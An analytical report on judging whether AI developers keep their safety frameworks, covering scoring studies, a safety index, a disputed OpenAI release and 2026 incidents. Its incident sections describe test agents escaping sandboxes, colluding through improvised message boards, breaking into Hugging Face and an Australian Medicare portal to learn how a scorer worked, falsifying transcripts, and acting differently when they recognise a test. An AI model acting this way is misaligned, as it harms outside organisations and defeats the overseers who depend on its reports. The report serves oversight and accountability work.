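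The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the combinations, and all four researchers discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, which makes the 75.6% less impressive. The 117 initial disagreements average about seven indicators per company, or 24 percentage points of its score. The discussions may have settled most of them correctly, but a gap of a few points between two companies is weak evidence of a real difference.

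In the version published in October 2025, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple the lowest, 13% (four of 30). In the text, they also list Anthropic and Microsoft at 83%, but those figures are inconsistent with the averages they give for groups that include the two companies.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but many received those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. A company whose models produce only text could gain up to four points this way, as many as Apple scored in total.

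Wang and colleagues seem to have been less lenient about model weights, although they acknowledge that extra security for weights makes little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. It would be fairer to leave irrelevant indicators out of a company's total in both cases.

A score of 1 is also easy to earn. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child safety organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment was too vague to support a stricter test, so the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

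### What a missing disclosure means

A score of 0 can mean that a company broke a commitment or that it published too little for anyone to tell. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling the public.

Suppose a company's documents show that it met 18 of 30 indicators and failed three, but don't cover the other nine. Under the researchers' rule it scores 18 ÷ 30, or 60%. Its true score could be anywhere from 60%, if it failed all nine, to 90% (27 ÷ 30), if it met them all. A company that disclosed its results on all 30 indicators, meeting 18 and failing 12, would also score 60%, but that would be its true score.

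If undisclosed indicators were left out instead, the first company would score 18 ÷ 21, or 86%, but it could raise that score by hiding its three failures.

| Treatment of undisclosed indicators | Company discloses its 3 failures | Company hides them |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60% | 60% |
| Leave them out | 86% | 100% |
| Report the possible range | 60% to 90% | 60% to 100% |

Counting silence as failure at least means companies can't gain by hiding bad results, since they score the same whether they hide or reveal them. Reporting the range is more accurate, and the range widens as a company hides more. But the range is correct only if the company's evidence for the 18 successes is true, which nobody outside the company has checked.

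Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, and that some have good reasons for secrecy, especially about security. They defend their rule because the commitments were public and high-profile, and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also think it makes comparisons fairer, because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. The rule is a reasonable way to measure whether companies account for their promises in public, but the average score of 52% does not mean that they kept about half of them.

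How much a company's silence about a promised measure reveals depends on how often companies that have the measure disclose it. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all companies run a bug bounty and 95% of those advertise it. Then only about 5% of the companies that don't mention a bounty have one. Now suppose that half of all companies have a programme to detect insider threats, but only 20% of those disclose it. Then about 44% of the companies that don't mention a programme have one, so silence is almost no evidence that a company lacks one.

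The eight companies that scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws probably deserve more criticism than the 11 that scored zero on model weights, because a bounty can't work unless outsiders know about it. Some of those eight may still have had a bounty with unclear terms. Salesforce, for instance, ran one but did not specify that it covered AI systems, so it got no credit.

### Grading the text of safety frameworks

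Missing information is less of a problem for someone who grades a framework as a document. A framework that contains no promise to pause development has a gap, whatever the company does in practice.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make the criteria more concrete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework receives 0% for a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately well and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm promises.

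Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI received 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is aspirational, as Stelling and colleagues say, so 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic manages risk a third as well as it should.

The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. The ceiling was 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying promises that their competitors have already made, although no company has yet shown that it can keep all of them at once. The gap was widest for governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive role responsible for risk.

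The method is better at showing whether a framework contains a promise than whether the promise is good. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also promise an outside audit and then hire an incompetent auditor. The grades also go out of date quickly. The study used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the company's score does not reflect the weaker commitment to pausing in version 3.0.

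The researchers also disclose a potential conflict of interest. They work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. They publish a quotation and their reasoning for every score, so readers can at least check whether they were generous to G42.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The evidence includes company documents, safety benchmarks run by outsiders, reports of serious incidents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts grade each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averages their grades. The table shows the overall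 results and three of the six areas. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | C+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F |
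| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

The letter grades make some small differences look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the value of a C+. Readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The five companies that answered took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer such surveys, but answering also gives the experts more evidence to credit. Taking part is also one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a statement on superintelligence in October 2025, which measures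 its opinions more than its conduct.

Mistral objected that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, so it has less control over what happens to them afterwards. This may explain a low grade for protecting safeguards against modification, though the risk remains. Mistral has also not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul in 2024, and its approach to releasing models doesn't explain that.

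The index is designed to put public pressure on companies. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants to make safety practices "visible and comparable" and so counteract the commercial pressure to neglect them. A simple ranking suits that aim, but it is less useful for checking whether a company kept a particular promise.

### Quality, disclosure and compliance

Whether a company's framework is good, whether it is public and whether the company follows it are separate questions. The three assessments address different questions, so they can rank the same companies differently.

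| Assessment | What it measures best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a company has published evidence that it kept its promises | Whether silent companies kept theirs |
| Stelling and colleagues | How much a framework commits the company to do | Whether staff follow it |
| AI Safety Index | Experts' overall view of a company's promises, openness and known conduct | How much each of these contributed to the overall grade |

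A company's place in a ranking depends partly on what the graders assess. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, a gap too small to rank the two frameworks, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the text of the frameworks. They gave Meta credit for describing in detail how a catastrophe could happen, and marked Google DeepMind down for vague phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Broader assessments also count safety research and reports on individual models, and they suggest Google DeepMind does better in those areas.

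Whether companies follow their frameworks is the hardest of the three questions to answer from documents. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may underrate a company that is careful but publishes little, and overrate one that promises a lot but doesn't follow through. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without an independent audit. Sometimes, though, a company publishes enough for outsiders to allege that it broke a specific promise.

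### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, together with a system card, which is a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Within days a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the release had broken OpenAI's own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The argument has four steps:

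1. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity.
2. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment.
3. OpenAI does not appear to have had those safeguards in place before the release.
4. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework.

The first step is not in dispute, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as a precaution, taken because the company's tests could not rule out High capability. The system card also partly supports the third step. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

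The main disagreement is over the second step. OpenAI said in the system card that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could suggest that any internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity required these safeguards, even if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it would clarify its narrower meaning in future versions.

OpenAI denied that the model had shown such autonomy, but acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for it and had relied on proxies. The card's other evidence is mixed. OpenAI described the model's results in simulated cyberattacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model could not solve any of its challenges in planning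 and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the relevant autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for working independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

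The critics seem to have the better argument about the wording. OpenAI accepts that people could read its framework as the critics did, and readers can judge a company only by the text it has published. A promise does little to constrain a company that can wait until the promise becomes inconvenient to explain what it meant. Whether OpenAI broke the law is less clear, because a court might accept its interpretation of an ambiguous clause. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

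The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and there seems to have been no public ruling since. OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if internal records showed that its staff had applied the narrower meaning for months than if the records showed that staff had adopted it in the week of the release.

### Which breaches documents can reveal

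Readers can tell from public documents whether a company has disclosed a safety framework, and can find much of the evidence they need to judge whether the framework is good. They can rarely confirm that the company follows it, but they can sometimes identify a breach, such as when the company never publishes a report it promised.

| What goes wrong | What outsiders can compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
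| A promised document does not appear | The promise and the company's publications | xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results |
| A document appears late | The deadline and the publication date | A developer that promises a risk report every six months publishes one after eight |
| Two documents conflict | The framework and the report on a model | The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex |
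| A promise becomes weaker | Successive versions of the framework | xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that its final version left out |

The two xAI cases come from Stelling and colleagues. The thresholds xAI dropped had appeared only in a draft, so dropping them was not a breach. But Grok 4, which xAI released the month before the final version, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. Someone who read only the final framework would not know this. Stelling and colleagues also found that six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had published no framework at all despite promising one. Readers can check this in a few minutes, and it is hard to dispute.

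Documents are much weaker evidence about what happens inside a company. They usually won't show that staff skipped a test, ran it carelessly, gave too many people access to model weights or approved an exception in private. They can also omit serious failures. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed cases in which their models escaped from a test environment. No law in force required companies to tell the public about such cases, so other developers may have had undisclosed cases too.

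Companies that disclose more give critics more material, which is a problem for anyone comparing companies by their documents. OpenAI's system card explained the disputed clause and disclosed the limits of the company's monitoring and its lack of a good test for autonomy. Without those details, outsiders would have found the complaint harder to assess. If graders penalize every admission and give no credit for disclosure, companies will probably start writing shorter reports.

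Companies could make compliance easier to judge without revealing much more about their models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within about six months of making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments alongside the company's actions, but caution that the page doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

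A developer could publish a similar list with every new model, marking each clause of its framework as met, not met, not applicable or confidential. Graders could then distinguish confidential clauses from unmet ones instead of scoring both as zero. A false entry would be riskier for the company than saying nothing, because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about compliance with a framework.

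## What incidents and outside tests show about AI developers

Public documents rarely show whether a developer's safeguards work, but three incidents in 2026 gave outsiders some evidence. In each case, a developer was testing its AI models when they broke into other organisations' computer systems. The incidents show a good deal about how quickly developers notice and disclose failures, but less about whether a developer followed its safety framework.

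### Four kinds of outcome data

A safety framework is mostly meant to prevent harm, so its results are hard to observe. Anyone judging one by outcomes can look for four kinds of evidence, and the developer has some control over all of them.

| Evidence | Example | Who holds the data | Can the developer withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A model breaks into another company's systems | The developer has the fullest record; the victim may have traces | Often, unless the victim notices or a law requires a report |
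| Near misses | Staff find that a model has taken over an internal server, and shut it down | Usually only the developer | Yes, in most cases |
| Independent test results | An outside group measures how much a model helps with cyberattacks | The tester and the developer | Often in part, through the terms on access and redaction |
| Confirmed misuse | Investigators establish that a criminal used a model in a fraud | The developer has the account records; police and victims have the rest | Partly, since victims can speak but may not know which model was involved |

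Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents to officials, but coverage is patchy. In Australia, disclosure was still entirely up to companies when the government promised new rules in November 2026, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) exploited flaws in supporting software and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

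Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI disclosed its role quickly. It noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and made its role public on 21 July.

OpenAI's handling of earlier warnings looks worse. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to the cyber test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, added protections and resumed the tests on 7 July. The activity that led to the Hugging Face attack began the next day.

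Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and it deserves credit for publishing the dates even though they embarrass it. The signs were also near misses that mattered, because they shared a cause with the later attack. A count of the external breaches OpenAI knew about would have stayed at zero until 20 July.

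### What METR added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

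OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. If METR is right, a company that only hid the answers better would leave that motive in place.

METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, always in small trials that were easy to spot. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. An auditor who relies on a developer's logs would need to know which is right.

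METR also tested whether its evidence was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added 1,196 (some of them duplicates), found by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this it estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The check resembles comparing nursing homes' reports with hospital bills, but OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages, so the check could not reveal anything missing from both.

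The investigation left several of OpenAI's claims unchecked:

- It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security compromise extended or how well OpenAI investigated it.
- Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Formally it began on 26 June, but METR had almost no transcripts from before 7 July. The dates of the earlier warnings therefore depend on OpenAI's word.
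- METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. In July METR had asked for exactly this kind of access, along with the chance to analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.
- OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions.

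### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

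Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

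The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day, started notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. Without the search, the public count of such incidents at Anthropic would probably have stayed at zero.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The false information it gave the models supports this view, but Anthropic also reports evidence against it. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also cautiously suggests that newer models respond better, but each model faced a different scenario,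 so the comparison is weak. Running all three models many times through the same scenario would be a much better test.

When Anthropic published this account, no outside investigation had added to it. The company was discussing a review with METR, and a later post still described that review as planned. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, but it had provided the environment that failed.

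### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test. After failing to get some data from one agency, it broke into another agency's statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read non-public statistics and internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs, and the Australian government learned of it only because OpenAI sent an email. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" otherwise, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

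The government announced the breach on 24 September, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. That was 97 days after it happened. Documents released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, make it possible to divide up the delay:

- OpenAI took about 53 days to find the breach, from 19 June to 11 August.
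- It took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- The government took 14 days to make the news public. Staff didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard of it only after nine days.

(TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the time from breach to notification at 84 days rather than 83, because it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.)

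OpenAI said it took 30 days because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A few days of checking would be reasonable, but the portal may have remained open to other attackers for all 30. Kwon later accepted that OpenAI should have shared partial information sooner. When OpenAI found that an agent had improperly accessed a New South Wales system, it told the state within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

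The official inquiries added more about the disclosure than about what the agent did, which is still known largely from OpenAI's account. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed the weakness, and the documents showed delays on both sides. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting within set time limits.

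A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have cut about 27 of the 97 days. It would not have shortened the 53 days before OpenAI looked, so a reporting rule also needs to require companies to search.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's earliest breach | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | April | 19 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Developer identified it | 20 July | 24 July | 11 August |
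| Developer began telling those affected | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Developer's role became public | 21 July | 30 July | 24 September |

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI's safeguards clearly failed in the attack on Hugging Face. Whether the failure also breached the company's safety framework depends on what the framework required for these models in July. Each of the three possible findings would call for a different response.

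| Finding | What would have to be true | Records that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI broke its framework | The framework required a safeguard for these models, and OpenAI did not have it in place | The ratings OpenAI gave the models before July, and the settings of the test environment on 7 July |
| OpenAI followed its framework, which was inadequate | OpenAI applied every safeguard the framework required, and the agents got out anyway | The approval for the test, with the reasons staff gave for considering the controls sufficient |
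| The framework did not cover the case | Its requirements applied to releases or ordinary internal use, but not to models under test | The version in force, and any guidance on its meaning that OpenAI wrote before the incident |

Some public evidence suggests a breach. The agents worked for days on a complex attack, which looks like the combination of High cyber capability and long-range autonomy at issue in the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. But an auditor would have to judge what OpenAI knew before the attack. The warnings in May and June matter because OpenAI could hardly treat long-range autonomy as hypothetical if its staff had already seen signs of it.

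OpenAI's own account fits the second finding better. OpenAI says its test environment had several layers of isolation but failed because agents coordinated unexpectedly and found previously unknown software flaws. If the framework required only reasonable isolation, OpenAI may have complied. In that case, the decision to resume testing on 7 July would be the hardest to defend, and an auditor should ask who made it and what they knew.

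The third finding is plausible because the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, although a small number of staff used it for research outside the test. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers in a version with more safeguards. The framework could therefore cover only one of the models, or cover both in normal use but neither during a test.

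The published evidence can't settle whether OpenAI complied. METR asked seven questions, none of them about compliance, although one was about whether the models were in internal use or only under test. An auditor should start with the third finding, since a company can't break or satisfy a requirement that did not apply. If the framework turns out not to have covered the tests, OpenAI should not get credit for compliance. It should extend the framework, because the incident shows that a model can do serious damage before release.

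OpenAI also says that in experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software it uses in its products. If the result is right, it is encouraging about the products, but it comes from a preliminary test that OpenAI designed itself. It also doesn't show that the framework's requirements for testing were adequate.

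### When a model recognises a test

A test result is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Models increasingly detect signs that they are in a test, and may then behave differently. The EU's tests of social media companies had a similar weakness, because the companies could tell roughly when they were being tested.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of its test runs. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognises the test and at rate b when it does not:

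measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If a is 0.1% and b is 2%, the results depend heavily on r.

| Share of test runs the model recognises | Measured rate of misbehaviour | Rate in real use, if the model never suspects a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 80% | 0.48% | 2% |
| 95% | 0.20% | 2% |

If a developer's next model were better at recognising tests, the developer could report that misbehaviour had fallen from 0.48% to 0.20%, even though users saw as much of it as before.

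Tests can also make a model look worse than it does in ordinary use, if it is more willing to cause harm in what it takes for a simulation. Such a model would still be dangerous whenever it mistook reality for a test. Anthropic's models attacked real companies partly because they thought the companies were part of an exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

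OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more reassuring, seeing fairly strong evidence that current models are not pursuing long-term goals beyond the task when they cheat. These views are compatible, since a model that cheats only to succeed at one task can still adapt its behaviour to whoever is checking. In the Hugging Face incident, agents tried hard to satisfy a check on their records that OpenAI had not actually set up.

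Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing separate results for runs in which the model's output mentions a possible test. This helps only if any such suspicion appears in the output. Evaluators can also compare test results with records from real use, which usually requires the developer's help.

### What outside tests can confirm

Even without this problem, testing a model gives only indirect evidence of whether its developer follows its framework. Such a test can contradict a claim that the model is below a capability threshold, as METR's November review of Anthropic partly did, or that a safeguard stops a certain kind of attack.

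A reassuring result is also weak evidence if the testers had too little time to find problems. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and received four, according to NPR. A voluntary standard for such work suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed why, so readers can take the limits into account. Evaluators have no common rule on what they must report, and a similar result without that disclosure would look stronger than it was.

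Government testers can also show whether a problem is limited to one company. METR notes that agents from other companies have improvised message boards too, and cites an incident report on cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The behaviour OpenAI found is therefore unlikely to be a fault of its models alone, though that doesn't excuse how OpenAI responded to the warnings.

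### Why incident counts mislead

METR had documented 44 incidents by late July 2026 in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. Such a list is useful for finding common causes, but ranking developers by how often they appear on it would be a mistake.

**Companies that search harder find more incidents.** By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, covering tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A developer that kept few records and never looked at them could truthfully report knowing of no incidents.

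**Nobody has agreed what one incident is.** A single entry in an international database, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers all three of Anthropic's breaches, which Anthropic counts as three incidents. Others could count six test runs, or the 15 systems that ran the malicious package. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or 700.

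A developer that gives agents more tools, more time and harder tasks creates more chances for something to go wrong. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Two developers with identical models could therefore have very different records simply because one set more impossible tasks.

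**The worst outcomes have not happened.** These breaches are serious but fall far short of the catastrophes that safety frameworks address, and the absence of a catastrophe so far puts only a loose upper limit on the risk of one. A company could also greatly reduce break-ins during tests without reducing the risk that someone uses its models to make a biological weapon.

### Making the counts comparable

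Dividing the number of affected organisations by the number of agent runs can make comparisons between companies more misleading if they count different kinds of runs. Anthropic found three affected organisations in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. OpenAI has spoken of reviewing "billions" of runs. If that means two billion, and 100 organisations were affected, the rate is one in 20 million. OpenAI would then look more than 400 times safer, but this would be misleading because Anthropic counted only cyber tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, while most of OpenAI's runs may have offered little opportunity for harm.

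A better denominator is the number of runs in which an agent could act on a computer system, with separate figures for training, testing, internal use and customers' use. Developers should also report runs with full safeguards separately from those without, and give the total hours, because a run may last a minute or several days. Runs that influence one another are not independent. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared information, so counting them as 700 separate failures would exaggerate how often such attacks begin.

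The count also needs an adjustment for how thoroughly each company looked:

estimated incidents = incidents found ÷ (share of runs searched × share of incidents the search catches)

In this invented example, the company that reports fewer incidents has twice as many.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share searched | 100% | 20% |
| Share of incidents the search catches | 90% | 50% |
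| Incidents found | 45 | 10 |
| Estimated incidents | 50 | 100 |

An outside group could estimate the catch rate by planting known examples in the records and counting how many the company's search finds. Real incidents may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the estimate would probably be too high. Company B would also have to choose its 20% at random.

Comparable counts depend on a shared reporting rule as well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, lists choices that any such rule has to make, including who reports, which types of incident count and whether harm must already have occurred. For agents that break into computer systems, a workable rule might require each developer to:

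- report every case in which an agent gains access that nobody authorised, whether or not it causes damage, and treat all access from one connected attack as a single incident
- report near misses inside the company separately, such as the server compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July
- warn the affected organisation within 72 hours of finding credible evidence, even if the investigation is incomplete
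- search a random sample of its runs every quarter, and publish the sample size and estimated catch rate even when it finds nothing.

Developers should probably report near misses to a regulator confidentially, at least at first. If newspapers ranked companies by how many they reported, staff would have a reason to classify fewer events as near misses. The regulator could still publish industry totals and compare each developer's reports with those from victims and outside testers.

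## Auditing compliance inside an AI company

Outside tests and incident reports rarely show whether a developer kept its promises, so someone independent has to read the company's records. A compliance audit is an independent examination of whether a developer followed its safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call it a third-party compliance review, because "audit" tends to suggest a legal duty and a higher level of assurance.

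They expect three benefits. Staff tend to follow rules more closely when they expect a check. Outsiders, including rival developers, get better evidence than the company's own statements. The board may also learn of lapses that managers never reported.

A compliance audit does not establish whether the framework is adequate. That requires what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the way the company applies it are enough to control the risks. An auditor who does both should report the results separately.

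*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a narrower role for outside assessors. They confirm the developer's own evaluations, test its safety claims by other methods, and supply expertise or staff that it lacks. The developer decides when to bring them in and how thorough their assessment is. The report expressly leaves out broader auditing and regulatory compliance. An assessor working on these terms might confirm that a test of biological knowledge measures what the company claims, without learning whether the company ran it on every model it had promised to test.

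### Turning a promise into checks

A framework might say that the company will test every major checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one point in its training) for dangerous capabilities before staff start using it. An auditor would first identify which version of the framework applied on each relevant date, then decide what would count as keeping the promise.

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The auditor can grade the promise as written, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. The auditor can instead break it into controls, meaning specific procedures or technical measures that either exist or don't, or score the maturity of the company's processes on a five-level scale, from improvised to optimised. Homewood and colleagues think scoring maturity probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, and controls seem the best fit here. The table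 shows four controls that could apply to the checkpoint promise.

| What has to be true | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know which checkpoints are major | A written definition, based on computing power or test scores | The definition and the date somebody wrote it |
| Nobody overlooks one | Software that adds each major checkpoint to a register | The register, compared with the computing records |
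| Testing comes first | A lock on staff access until a named person signs off the results | Access logs and the times of the sign-offs |
| The tests are thorough | A fixed set of tests with a minimum amount of effort | Test logs, and a repeat of some tests |

Homewood and colleagues outline a procedure in which the company or a firm it hires identifies the controls before the audit, and the auditor tests a random selection of them. This saves time, but it lets the company influence the standard it is judged by, as platforms can when they supply benchmarks for their EU audits. For example, if the company defined a major checkpoint as one it plans to release, it could leave most of its models untested and still pass. The auditor should therefore approve the definitions before seeing any results and publish them with the findings.

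Some clauses depend entirely on the company's own judgement. For these, the auditor should report that nobody can determine compliance, rather than record a pass. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list such clauses so the company can make them more specific in the next version.

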